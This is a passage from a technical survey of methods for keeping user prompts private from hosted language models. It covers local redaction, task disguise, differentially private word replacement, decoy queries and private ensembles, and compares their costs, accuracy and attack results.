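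SurrogateShield leaves job titles in the prompt because occupations are not among the 22 types of detail it detects. It does warn about ten risky combinations of details, such as postcode, birth date and gender, which together single out 87 per cent of Americans. None of the ten includes a job title. Jathanna acknowledges this gap, giving the example of a doctor who writes that they are the only radiologist at a regional hospital.

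PrivScope would treat the job as another item, and its local model should label it as unnecessary for finding a neurologist. PrivScope could replace the town with a region, the date with a week in March and the tremor with a neurological concern. The host would then search for neurologists in eastern Montana with appointments around that week, and the device would sort the results by distance and check the date. The request would reveal to the host that somebody in the region has a neurological problem, which is hard to avoid when asking for a neurologist.

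The comparison changes if the writer asks whether something at work could be causing the tremor. Taxidermists handle solvents and tanning chemicals, so the answer depends on the job. The town no longer matters, so SurrogateShield can replace it with a false one without harming the answer. An editor like PrivScope, which Seeam and colleagues tested only on searches for medical providers, would have to send the job or replace it with something like "works with solvents". To choose that phrase, the local model would first have to work out which part of the job might matter, which is much of what the writer wanted to find out.

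### Scoring indirect clues

Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, try to measure how much an ordinary phrase, such as the taxidermist's job, gives away. Small classifiers on the device estimate how strongly a text $q$ reveals a sensitive attribute $a$, and this estimate is $G(a\mid q)$. The program hides one phrase at a time and records how far the evidence falls:

$$C_i = \max_a\,\big[\,G(a\mid q)-G(a\mid q_{\setminus i})\,\big]_+ .$$

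Here $q_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with phrase $i$ hidden, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. The phrase's privacy score $P_i$ is the larger of $C_i$ and its score from an ordinary detector of names and numbers.

Hiding every suspicious phrase would make many prompts useless, so PromptGraph also scores pairs. The dependency $I_{ij}$ is high if phrase $i$ becomes much harder to guess once phrase $j$ is hidden, or the other way round. The program then looks for the set $S$ of phrases to hide that maximises

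$$\sum_{i\in S} P_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{touching}\ S} I_{ij},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight usefulness gets. It adds the most profitable phrase again and again until no addition helps, and replaces the chosen phrases with numbered placeholders. On prompts of 256 phrases this took about 1.1 seconds, most of it for the pairs.

With the clue score $C_i$ in use and Llama-3.1-8B as the host's model, an attacker recovered 4.5 per cent of the exact hidden values and correctly inferred 34.7 per cent of the sensitive attributes. Without $C_i$, these figures rose to 23.3 and 55.5 per cent. But using $C_i$ lowered the quality score on programming tasks from 0.650 to 0.536.

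The same host answered 24.8 per cent of medical exam questions correctly when given PromptGraph's edited prompts. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25 per cent. Gu and colleagues report no score for unedited prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of this poor result comes from the editing and how much from the model.

### Disguising the purpose of a task

A prompt can reveal what the user is trying to do even if it contains no private facts. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even without names or numbers, the request suggests an emergency. In the paper's tests on 100 tasks, the host's model still identified the setting or the type of problem on its first guess 93 to 99 per cent of the time after the sensitive values were removed.

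Their system, PriCon, has a local model turn the task into a different one with the same solution. For one type of supply, let hospital $h$ need $d_h$ units and receive $x_h$. With a stock of $B$ units, the authority wants to minimise

$$\sum_h w_h\,\ell_h(d_h-x_h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_h x_h\le B,$$

where $w_h$ is the hospital's priority and $\ell_h$ the harm done by a shortage. One can also deal with the hospitals in order and keep count of the units used so far. Each possible count after each hospital is a point on a map. Giving $x_h$ units to the next hospital is a road to another point, with a length of $w_h\,\ell_h(d_h-x_h)$. The best allocation is then the shortest route across the map.

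PriCon presents this to the host as a question about finding the cheapest route through a communications network. The host replies with a method, and the local model translates it back and applies it to the real hospitals. If the local model gets stuck, it asks the host a follow-up question, disguised in the same way.

When PriCon disguised both the setting and the problem, the host's model never identified either on its first guess, and every task still reached a correct solution. PriCon needed an average of 5.6 to 7.2 rounds, compared with one for a direct question. It used 1.96 to 2.52 million tokens of the host's model, roughly three to five times the 0.49 to 0.65 million used for direct questions. PriCon also needs a capable local model, and one of the three "local" models in the tests was GPT-4o-mini, which is itself a hosted model that users cannot download.

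The method works for problems with a mathematical structure. Wang and colleagues say it is poorly suited to questions about a particular medication, because the answer depends on the facts of the case. For the same reason, a question about the taxidermist's tremor cannot be rewritten as a problem about network routes.

### Replacing words at random

The evidence for all these systems is what an attacker managed to recover in a test. Differential privacy, with its bound set by $\varepsilon$, offers a mathematical guarantee instead, if the client adds enough randomness to the text. *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (2022) introduced CusText, which gives each word a short list of similar words, 20 by default and including the word itself, and draws a replacement from the list. If $u(x,y)$ scores the similarity of words $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 1, the probability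 of replacing $x$ with $y$ is

$$\Pr[y\mid x]=\frac{e^{\varepsilon u(x,y)/2}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\varepsilon u(x,y')/2}} .$$

If the 20 scores are evenly spaced, from 1 for the word itself down to 0, the word is left unchanged 6 per cent of the time with $\varepsilon=1$. Even with $\varepsilon=10$, where the bound is very weak, it is left unchanged only 23 per cent of the time.

Changing so many words independently damages the answer badly. *InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which its own version of the method, at $\varepsilon=2$, turned "Sam lives in downtown Boston" into "Lin living at city Barcelona". GPT-4 then continued the story with cafes and beaches. SurrogateShield would also change the name and the city, but it would leave the grammar intact, use the same substitutes throughout and reverse them in the reply. With random replacement, the facts no longer fit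 together, and the device cannot simply swap the original words back in because the reply is about something else.

The guarantee is also weaker than the value of $\varepsilon$ suggests. It applies to one word at a time, so for a passage of 50 words with $\varepsilon=1$ each, the bound on the whole passage is $e^{50}$, which is too large to give any meaningful protection. Some words are not protected. *A Different Level Text Protection Mechanism With Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a procedure that leaves any word outside a fixed vocabulary unchanged. The version of CusText that Tong and colleagues tested likewise leaves proper nouns unchanged, along with common words such as "the". Even at $\varepsilon=0.01$, an attacker recovered a large part of the original text. Tong and colleagues put the share at 40 per cent in one description of this result and at up to 60 per cent in another.

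InferDPT changes every word of the prompt that is in its vocabulary and deletes the rest before sending the prompt to the host. A local 7-billion-parameter model then reads the original prompt and the host's continuation of the altered one, and writes a new continuation using the parts that fit the original. For 100 tokens, altering the prompt took less than 0.06 seconds, the host's continuation 2.83 seconds and the local model's 3.57 seconds, so the user waited 2.3 times as long as for the host alone.

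The hosted model's noisy answer helps more with some kinds of text than with others. Tong and colleagues scored the continuations on MAUVE, which measures how closely text resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. For news articles, GPT-4 scored 0.671, the local model alone 0.197 and InferDPT 0.587 at $\varepsilon=3$. For scientific papers the scores were 0.736, 0.366 and 0.395, so the noisy answer from GPT-4 raised the local model's score by only 0.029.

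Continuing an article is a lenient test because many continuations are acceptable. Gu and colleagues ran InferDPT on tasks with more definite answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the host's model, InferDPT scored 0.042 on summarizing conversations and 0.263 on programming, compared with 0.149 and 0.536 for PromptGraph.

### What the host still has to read

Most of these methods barely increase the host's computation. SurrogateShield's substitutes are about as long as the text they replace, PrivScope shortened the messages by 18 per cent, and PAPILLON raised the bill by a fifth. PriCon is the exception because it uses three to five times as many tokens. The host can still batch edited prompts with those of other users. The client does most of the extra work, which takes a few hundredths of a second for pattern matching or several seconds for a local language model.

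Removing private details locally gives the user a much weaker guarantee than encryption would. An attack test shows only what one model recovered from one set of prompts. A host that keeps its logs for years can try again with a better model and combine many prompts from the same person. The host usually also has the customer's account, payment details and network address, so removing a name from the text may not conceal who is asking. Removing names better protects other people mentioned in the prompt, such as a clinic's patients.

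However, private details are often irrelevant to the question. A programmer who wants help with a faulty billing program does not need to send the host real customers' names and card numbers. Fake ones in the same format work just as well, and substituting them takes 26 ms. For prompts like this, careful substitution is probably enough, as long as the software finds every private detail.

Removing private details locally is not enough when the question is about the private information itself. A company that wants a hosted model to look for weaknesses in a confidential contract can change the parties' names, but it still has to send the host the terms.

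## Hiding the real query among decoys

A client that cannot remove the private part of a question can send the question along with decoys. The host answers all of them, and the client keeps only the answer to the real one. The host knows that the real question is one of the ten or thirty it received, but has to guess which. Answering ten questions should take about ten times as much computation as answering one, and recent systems try to reduce this overhead.

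### Writing false endings

In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe DP-SPD, a system whose decoys start with the same words as the real prompt. The client splits the prompt into a prefix and a suffix, and a setting $r$ fixes the share of tokens in the suffix. In the paper's example, adapted from a real chat, the prefix is "what is a biggest salary for Embedded" and the suffix is "Developer in Automotive industry with 7 year experience".

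The client then adds noise to the prefix. It takes each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), adds a random vector, and replaces the token with the one whose embedding is nearest to the result. If the noise is weak, this is usually the original token. A small language model on the client reads the noisy prefix and writes $k$ false suffixes. In the example, $k$ is 4, and the decoys ask about a systems architect in Germany, a systems engineer in Bangalore, a firmware engineer in China and a systems programmer in Europe.

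The client adds separate noise to each suffix, shuffles the $k+1$ candidates and remembers the position of the real one. The host runs its model on all of them and returns the answers in the same order. If the host accepts embeddings, the client can send the noisy vectors directly. Most commercial services accept only text, so the client sends them the tokens nearest to those vectors.

All the candidates use the same noisy copy of the prefix. If each had its own noise, the host could average the copies and recover the original.

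### Why the bound falls slowly

DP-SPD uses a version of differential privacy in which the permitted ratio is $e^{\varepsilon c}$, where $c$ is the distance between the embeddings of two possible suffixes. Similar suffixes are therefore harder to tell apart than very different ones. Shuffling is supposed to strengthen this guarantee. The argument comes from *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020), which covers data collection where many people each send one noisy report and a trusted program shuffles the reports.

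Suppose the host wants to know whether the real suffix is $s$ or $s'$, which are a distance of 1 apart. Noise sometimes makes a decoy indistinguishable from a noisy copy of $s$ or $s'$. Feldman and colleagues call such a decoy a clone, and show that each decoy becomes one with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$, with clones of $s$ and $s'$ equally likely. Since the order is random, the host can only count how many candidates look like $s$ and how many look like $s'$. The real query raises one of these counts by 1.

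With 100 clones, chance alone typically moves each count by about 5, so one extra is hard to notice. With 400 clones, chance moves it by about 10, and the extra one is half as noticeable. The leak therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, and halving it takes about four times as many queries. At a distance of 1, the resulting bound for DP-SPD is

$$\varepsilon'' = \log\!\left(1+\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\left(\frac{8\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon}\log(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{k+1}}+\frac{8e^{\varepsilon}}{k+1}\right)\right),$$

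where $\delta$ is a small probability that the guarantee fails.

This argument needs many more queries than DP-SPD provides. With nine decoys and $\varepsilon=3$, the expected number of clones is 0.45, and there are none 63 per cent of the time. Feldman and colleagues prove their bound only for at least $16\,e^{\varepsilon}\log(2/\delta)$ reports. If $\delta$ is one in 100,000, that is about 900 queries for $\varepsilon=1.5$ and 3,900 for $\varepsilon=3$, while Liu and colleagues use between 10 and 50. Feldman and colleagues also give numerical evidence that shuffling adds no protection when there are too few reports.

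Even without this condition, the formula would not help at such sizes. For $\varepsilon=1.5$ and 50 queries, it gives 1.93, a weaker guarantee than the noise alone provides.

DP-SPD nevertheless relies on shuffling and adds less noise when there are more decoys. In one test with nine decoys and a target of $\varepsilon=3$, Liu and colleagues set the noise for the private part of the text at $\varepsilon=7.82$, which allows a ratio of about 2,500 instead of 20. The weaker noise also explains why accuracy improves with more decoys. On film reviews at a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1.5, accuracy rose from 66.4 per cent with 9 decoys to 78.4 per cent with 39.

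### What the extra queries cost

Let one plain run on the whole prompt cost 1. Without any sharing, $k$ decoys bring the cost to $k+1$. If all candidates share a fraction $p=1-r$ of their tokens, the host can process that part once, keep its KV cache, and run only the suffixes separately. The cost is then

$$p+(k+1)(1-p).$$

For $k=24$ and $p=0.8$ this comes to $0.8+25\times0.2=5.8$ runs instead of 25. Liu and colleagues timed prompts of 1,024 tokens, for which one plain run took 175 ms:

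| Decoys | Shared prefix | Runs by the formula | Measured time | Time relative to one plain run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 10 | 1,527 ms | 8.7 |
| 9 | 40% | 6.4 | 1,078 ms | 6.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 2.8 | 533 ms | 3.0 |
| 24 | none | 25 | 3,868 ms | 22.1 |
| 24 | 40% | 15.4 | 2,500 ms | 14.3 |
| 24 | 80% | 5.8 | 1,003 ms | 5.7 |

With 24 decoys, sharing 80 per cent of the prompt should make the computation 4.3 times faster, but the measured speedup was 3.86. The shared run took almost exactly as long as the formula predicts. The speedup fell short because, without sharing, the 25 prompts took only 22 times as long as one, presumably because the GPU works more efficiently on a large batch.

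The formula covers only the prompt. The host must also generate $k+1$ answers, and sharing a prefix does not shorten them. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, plain inference processes 1,500 tokens. With 24 decoys and $p=0.8$, the host processes 5,800 prompt tokens and 12,500 answer tokens, about twelve times as many in total. For a short question with a long answer, the factor is close to 25. The user's wait grows by a smaller factor because the host can generate the answers in parallel, but a host that charges by the token will bill for all 25.

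The client also needs time to write the decoys. On 48 GB Nvidia RTX A6000 cards, writing nine took 0.8 seconds with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 3.8 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter one. Even the shorter time exceeds the 0.53 seconds that the host needs to process a long prompt with nine decoys. Writing decoys for such a prompt would also take longer than 0.8 seconds, because the reported speed of 321 tokens per second implies suffixes of about 29 tokens, whereas a fifth of a 1,024-token prompt is 205 tokens. The larger models wrote more natural decoys, but an attack based on how predictable each candidate was did no better than chance with any of the models, so a small one may be good enough against that attack.

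The client can put the decoys inside one prompt instead of sending separate queries. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a therapist. The program adds a request for a dentist, asks the chatbot to answer the two separately, and then removes the part about the dentist. It recovered the right answer 97.6 per cent of the time. The host processes one slightly longer prompt but still generates the extra answer. The method has the modest aim of confusing an advertising profile, and anyone who reads the prompt still learns that the user may want a therapist.

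### What the noise contributes

DP-SPD barely reduces the accuracy of the answers. Liu and colleagues tested a small model on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and on QNLI, which involves judging whether a sentence answers a question. At $\varepsilon=3$, accuracy on SST-2 was 90.6 per cent with DP-SPD and 92.0 per cent without protection. On QNLI it was 91.3 per cent with DP-SPD and 91.4 per cent without. CusText, which replaces words at random, reached only 79.1 per cent on SST-2 and 77.8 per cent on QNLI.

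Liu and colleagues also used 1,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3-32B answered 72.6 per cent of the factual questions correctly both with and without DP-SPD, and its answers to open-ended requests scored 4.716 out of 5 in both cases. InferDPT reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 36.6 per cent.

Such exact agreement in the scores suggests that the noise left almost all the WildChat text unchanged. The token counts for the other datasets support this inference. At the same $\varepsilon$, the noise changed 18 of 20,199 tokens in SST-2 and 323 of 262,051 in QNLI. If the real query reaches the host almost exactly as typed, nearly all the protection comes from the decoys. The argument about clones then has little support, since a decoy that the noise leaves unchanged will hardly ever look like the real suffix.

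Stronger noise does change the text, but it also makes the answers worse. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, accuracy on 500 SST-2 sentences fell from 94.2 to 87.5 per cent. A user cannot tell from $\varepsilon$ alone how much of a prompt will change, because that also depends on which model supplies the embeddings. In another test, the client left 98.5 per cent of the tokens unchanged with embeddings from a Qwen model and 77.9 per cent with those from a Gemma model.

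### Picking out the real query

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the shuffled candidates and asked it to find the real one.

| Decoys | Random guess | Standard test texts | WildChat queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 22.67% | 20.0% |
| 19 | 5% | 13.33% | 13.0% |
| 29 | 3.3% | 10.33% | |

On the standard texts, the attacker did 2.3 times as well as chance against 9 decoys and 3.1 times as well against 29, so tripling the number of queries cut its success rate by a little more than half. On WildChat with 9 decoys, it reproduced the user's exact query in 18.25 per cent of cases, so it could usually recover the query exactly when it chose the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a host could attack with a far better one.

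The settings that need the least computation seem to be the easiest to attack. Another of the paper's attacks picks a candidate based on how predictable each one is to a language model. On film reviews with 29 decoys, it found the real query 21 per cent of the time when the suffix was a fifth of the text, and 6 per cent when the suffix was four-fifths. One likely reason is that a long prefix gives many clues about how the text should continue, and the real ending fits them better than an invented one. Decoys made of random tokens offer almost no protection against this attack, which found the real query 98 per cent of the time.

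A long prefix also exposes more of the prompt, because every candidate contains the prefix and the decoys don't hide it. The prompt from the taxidermist in Elk Fork has 27 words. If it were split by words with $p=0.8$, the prefix would run from "I'm the only taxidermist" to "Find me a neurologist who", and the decoys would differ only in their versions of "can see me before 14 March". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed split doesn't account for where the sensitive details are, and suggest moving those details to the end of the prompt.

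### Sharing decoys between users

A client acting alone bears all the computational overhead of its decoys. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) spreads that overhead over many users with the help of a third party, the noise sampler, which must not collude with the host.

The user's software divides a prompt into a general instruction and private details. In "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?", the private detail is "Britain". The software encrypts this word so that only the host can read it, and sends it to a noise sampler with the unencrypted instruction and a list of alternatives, such as other countries. The sampler groups requests with the same meaning, combines the alternatives into decoys, and uses a small language model to discard implausible ones. It then shuffles everything and forwards it to the host.

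The host decrypts the details and answers each distinct prompt once. It masks every answer with random-looking numbers generated from a secret seed that the user supplied, so the sampler can deliver the answers without reading them. The sampler throws away the answers to the decoys, and each user's software removes the mask.

If each decoy appeared exactly once, the host could single out any detail that appeared more often. The sampler therefore adds a random number of copies of each combination. At $\varepsilon=1$, the setting in most of the tests, it adds about 1.5 copies on average. The copies require almost no extra computation because the host runs identical prompts only once.

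The saving depends on how often people ask the same kind of question. If a batch contains $B$ requests, a fraction $q_i$ of all requests use instruction $i$, and running that instruction with all its decoys costs $c_i$, the expected cost per request is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \left(1-(1-q_i)^B\right)c_i .$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the instruction appears in the batch at least once. If 500 people ask for restaurants, each in one of 50 countries, the host can answer everyone by running 50 prompts instead of 500. When only one person asks a question, batching saves nothing, because the host runs the whole set of decoys for that person alone.

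Real prompts need many decoys. On business, legal and medical questions, Mai and colleagues generated an average of 34 to 119 combinations per prompt. Sharing decoys among users cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 5.6 in batches of 5,000, and by 1.6 to 2.1 in batches of 100, compared with each user sending their own. Dividing the number of combinations by these savings gives a rough estimate of 6 to 60 runs per real question, whereas plain inference takes one.

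Commercial services generally charge for every prompt, including duplicates. To get the discount without the host's cooperation, Mai and colleagues add another independent party that removes duplicates before the prompts reach the host. That party can read the prompts, including the decoys.

The paper puts the total processing time at about 10 seconds with GPT-4o, compared with about 7 seconds for methods that replace words at random. This excludes the time to collect a batch of queries. The paper estimates that ChatGPT handles more than 11,500 queries a second, enough to fill a batch of 5,000 in under half a second. A service that gets one query a second would need 83 minutes.

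Like DP-SPD, SharedRequest hardly changes the quality of the answers. GPT-4o scored 0.900 on the business questions with SharedRequest and 0.899 without it. Shortening the prompts first, so that more of them match, lowered the score to 0.848. The protection again depends on plausible decoys. Classifiers trained to tell real prompts from decoys scored around 80 per cent when the sampler used random combinations, and at most 63 per cent when it discarded implausible ones.

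SharedRequest uses encryption but leaves part of each prompt readable. The sampler and the host can both read the general instruction, and the sampler also sees the alternatives. Both can therefore still tell that a request is about child custody, even if the names, dates and places are all hidden.

### When the same topic comes back

Decoys are much weaker over several questions, because only the real topic is likely to recur. Suppose a client adds nine decoys to every question, on topics chosen at random from a list of 1,000. After the first question, the host has ten topics to choose from. If the user asks about the same illness three times, the chance that any decoy topic also appears all three times is less than one in 1,000, so the host can identify the illness by counting how often each topic appears.

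Neither DP-SPD nor PromptPET addresses this. Liu and colleagues analyse single queries only, and Yang and colleagues exclude attacks that link prompts over time.

Removing the user's name does not prevent the host from linking prompts either. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that forward prompts to a host without identifying the user. They converted conversations to embeddings and matched each anonymous one to the most similar conversation from a known user. They correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of known users among programmers using coding agents, and for at most about 10 per cent among WildChat users. Both results allowed false matches for 10 per cent of the users who were not in the host's records. Rewriting the prompts to remove names and stylistic habits made almost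 no difference.

Pham and colleagues did not test decoys, but similar matching should work against them. With DP-SPD, the host normally knows which account sent the candidates, so it only has to find the candidate that best fits that account's history. SharedRequest makes this harder by hiding the account, but a programmer who keeps asking about the same unusual project might still stand out.

Follow-up questions are even harder to protect, because a chat program sends the earlier conversation with each new message. If the client puts the real conversation in the shared prefix, every candidate contains it and the host can read the earlier questions. The client can instead continue every decoy conversation alongside the real one.

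Continuing the decoy conversations over several turns removes most of the saving from a shared prefix. Suppose there are 24 decoys, each first prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are shared, and each turn adds 700 new tokens to every conversation. By the fifth turn, each conversation has 3,800 tokens, with only 800 shared. For Llama-3-8B, the host would need 9.9 GB for the KV caches, compared with 0.5 GB for the real conversation alone, or would have to recompute them, which takes about 20 times the computation of processing the real conversation alone. The client would also have to write believable follow-up questions for all 24 decoys.

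Decoys can also come from a consistent false identity, so that the false interests recur like the real ones. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) proposes this for AI agents that search the web, where an observer on the network tries to infer the prompt from the sites the agent visits. The client pairs each real prompt with one from an invented person whose traits conflict with the user's. In a simpler test without false identities, one decoy per prompt made the observer's reconstructions noticeably less accurate. The agent carries out each decoy task in full, so one decoy per prompt roughly doubles its work.

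## Combining the outputs of several model runs

A client that uses decoys requests ten answers and discards nine. An ensemble also runs the model several times, but every run contributes to the answer. Researchers use ensembles mainly to protect the people described in the prompts from whoever reads the output. The machine that runs the model normally still has access to all the prompts, so an ensemble alone does not hide anything from the host.

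### Voting with noise

Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The model does this better if the prompt contains examples, so the clinic includes 40 old messages, each from a different patient, that a nurse has labelled. The model's answers depend on these examples, so someone who sends many test messages and reads the labels might learn something about the 40 patients.

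*SnapAudit* (2025) describes a common defence called private voting. The clinic divides the 40 examples among ten prompts, four in each, and adds the new message to every prompt. It runs the model once on each prompt and counts the answers, say eight for "urgent" and two for "routine". It then adds a random number to each count and publishes only the label with the higher total.

Each patient's message appears in only one prompt, so changing that message can change at most one vote. A result of 8–2 could become 7–3 or 9–1. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt2$, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that shift. If a patient had messages in three prompts, changing them could change three votes, and the clinic would need more noise.

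For differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 5.3 on each count. With only ten votes, noise of this size often picks the wrong winner. The noise stays the same as the number of prompts grows, so more runs make the result more reliable:

| Prompts | Votes | Chance that the losing label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8–2 | 21% |
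| 20 | 16–4 | 5% |
| 40 | 32–8 | 0.06% |

These figures are for one published label. Each further label leaks a little more about the same 40 patients, so the clinic has to add more noise if it wants one bound to cover a whole day's messages. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes how to check such systems in practice by planting a distinctive example in one prompt and measuring how much the combined output shifts.

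### From labels to text

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) recommends voting when a task has a small set of possible answers, because the privacy loss of a longer answer adds up over its tokens. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the general procedure for generating text. The model predicts the next token from each of $n$ private prompts, a randomised rule combines the $n$ predictions into one token, and the program appends that token to every prompt before the next round. An answer of $T$ tokens therefore takes $nT$ passes through the model instead of $T$.

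The user's wait grows much less than this, because the GPU can read the weights once per decoding step for all the prompts. With Llama-3-8B on an H100, ten prompts of 2,000 tokens raise the minimum time per step only from 4.9 to 5.6 ms. But the ten prompts take up space in the batch that could have served ten users, and prefill takes ten times as long because it is limited by arithmetic.

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a way to vote on whole answers instead. The model writes $N$ answers from private examples and $N$ from public ones. A noisy clustering method groups similar answers, and the program picks the public answer nearest the centre of each group. The model then writes a final answer from the best candidates, so it writes $2N+1$ answers in all.

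### Why a hundred runs can shrink to about ten

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) studies how to write realistic synthetic records from a batch of $B$ private ones, a task that needs especially many runs. For each private record, the model gives every possible next token a score, which softmax would turn into a probability. An earlier method by Amin and colleagues limits each score to between $-C$ and $C$, averages each token's scores over the batch and draws a token at random based on these averages. One record can then change an average only by an amount proportional to $C/B$, which the randomness of the draw hides.

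Ordinary scores vary widely, so the limit $C$ has to be about 8 to 10 to avoid distorting them. The batch size $B$ must then be large too, because a large $C/B$ requires so much randomness that the text becomes incoherent. Vinod and colleagues found that this method could not produce coherent text with fewer than 50 to 100 records per batch.

InvisibleInk adds one run with no private record. That run already captures grammar and general knowledge, so the program limits only the difference that each private record makes:

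$$\bar\phi=\phi_{\text{pub}}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(\phi_i-\phi_{\text{pub}}).$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the scores from the run with record $i$, $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ holds the scores from the run without a record, and $\mathrm{clip}_C$ limits each entry to between $-C$ and $C$. The differences $\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}}$ are about a tenth the size of the scores, so $C=1$ is usually enough. The privacy loss for $T$ tokens is proportional to $TC^2/B^2$, so making $C$ eight times smaller allows the batch size $B$ to be eight times smaller with the same guarantee. For 500 tokens at $\varepsilon=10$, $C=8$ requires about a hundred records and $C=1$ requires about a dozen.

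On hospital discharge notes at $\varepsilon=10$, already a weak privacy guarantee, InvisibleInk reached MAUVE scores of 0.71 to 0.74 with 8 to 16 runs per token, and Amin's method reached 0.70 to 0.72 with 64 to 128 runs. The model scored 0.686 without any private notes, so the notes added only a few hundredths. At $\varepsilon=1$ with eight runs, the score was 0.669, slightly worse than using no notes.

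Another way to make an ensemble more efficient is to add less noise when its members agree. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies this to models trained on private data, and tokens on which all the models agree leak almost nothing about that data. The method guarantees that after a million published tokens, an attacker could correctly tell whether a given record was in the training data at most 51.08 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The experiments used GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards. They also showed that the models agree more when the text becomes repetitive, so the measurement understates the leak.

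### Blending predictions from one document

Voting needs records from many people, but *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) deals with a single document, such as a doctor's note or a court judgment, whose owner wants to publish a paraphrase without revealing details such as names and dates.

A tagging program first marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into $m$ groups, such as names, dates and places. The system then repeats these steps for each token of the paraphrase:

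1. It runs the model on the document with every sensitive token blanked out. This gives a public distribution $p_{\text{pub}}$ over possible next tokens.
2. For each group $i$, it runs the model on a version that shows only that group, which gives $p_i$.
3. It blends each $p_i$ with the public distribution, as $q_i=\lambda_i p_i+(1-\lambda_i)p_{\text{pub}}$, using the largest $\lambda_i$ from 0 to 1 that keeps $q_i$ within a set distance of $p_{\text{pub}}$.
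4. It averages the $q_i$, draws a token from the result and appends it to every version.

The measure of distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

$$D_2(P\,\|\,Q)=\log\sum_y\frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are the same. It must stay below a limit $b$ in both directions. Since the divergence never falls as $\lambda_i$ rises, the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes little time compared with running the model.

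Suppose there is one group, and the next word is either "Danish" or something else. The blanked-out document gives "Danish" a probability of 10 per cent, and the full document gives it 90 per cent. With $b=0.01$, the blend can raise the probability from 10 to at most 13 per cent. With $b=0.1$, it can reach 20 per cent. With $b=10$, the limit has no effect, and the probability is 90 per cent.

Steps 1 and 2 take $m+1$ passes through the model per generated token. The court judgments in the tests have eight types of private detail, so they need nine passes per token, or 8,100 for a 900-token paraphrase. If the user puts all the details into one group, this falls to two passes per token, or 1,800 in total. Thareja and colleagues estimate that the delay is about that of a single pass, because the passes can run in parallel. This is plausible for decoding, since nine copies of a 1,000-token document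 would add only about 7 per cent to the time of a Llama-3-8B step on an H100. Prefill gains less from sharing, because the versions of a document differ from the first sensitive word onwards, whereas the decoys of Liu and colleagues can have a long opening in common.

### What the extra run achieves

Some earlier methods need only one run per token. DP-Decoding, for example, blends the model's prediction with an equal chance for every token in the vocabulary. At its most private setting, it produced strings of unrelated words in several alphabets. DP-Fusion instead blends in a fluent prediction, so the text stays readable even when the privacy limit is strict.

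Fluent text can still omit most of the facts, so Thareja and colleagues gave a model only the paraphrases of passages from 100 court judgments and asked it multiple-choice questions about the passages. They also measured how close in meaning medical case reports were to their paraphrases. To test privacy, they simulated an attacker who knows the rest of the document and has to choose the hidden details from five candidates, so random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The table gives results for DP-Fusion with a single group.

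| Source of the paraphrase | Court: questions correct | Court: attack success | Medical: similarity to original | Medical: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 98% | 62.7% | 0.840 | 77.6% |
| Redacted document | 34% | 27.7% | 0.497 | 11.7% |
| DP-Fusion, $b=0.01$ | 37% | 26.0% | 0.500 | 9.3% |
| DP-Fusion, $b=5$ | 60% | 45.7% | 0.635 | 12.5% |
| DP-Fusion, $b=10$ | 85% | 56.3% | 0.830 | 20.5% |

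At the strict setting, DP-Fusion is hardly better than paraphrasing a redacted document, which takes half as many passes. At $b=10$ the court paraphrases keep most of the facts, but the attacker does nearly as well as with no protection. The medical results are much better: the paraphrases are almost as close to the original as unprotected ones, and the attacker does about as well as guessing. Private text makes up 56 per cent of all characters in the medical reports, compared with 16 per cent in the court documents, and Thareja and colleagues think this widens the gap.

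The mathematical guarantee does not explain the good medical result. With one group and the paper's settings, the bound for $T$ tokens is

$$\varepsilon = 2bT+\log(1/\delta),$$

with $\delta=0.001$. For 900 tokens and $b=10$, $\varepsilon$ is about 18,000, which guarantees nothing. Even the strictest setting with several groups has an average $\varepsilon$ of 16, which allows a ratio of nearly nine million. Part of that comes from the method of accounting, since the last term adds 6.9 even if the private words have no influence at all. The evidence for privacy is therefore mostly that the attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed.

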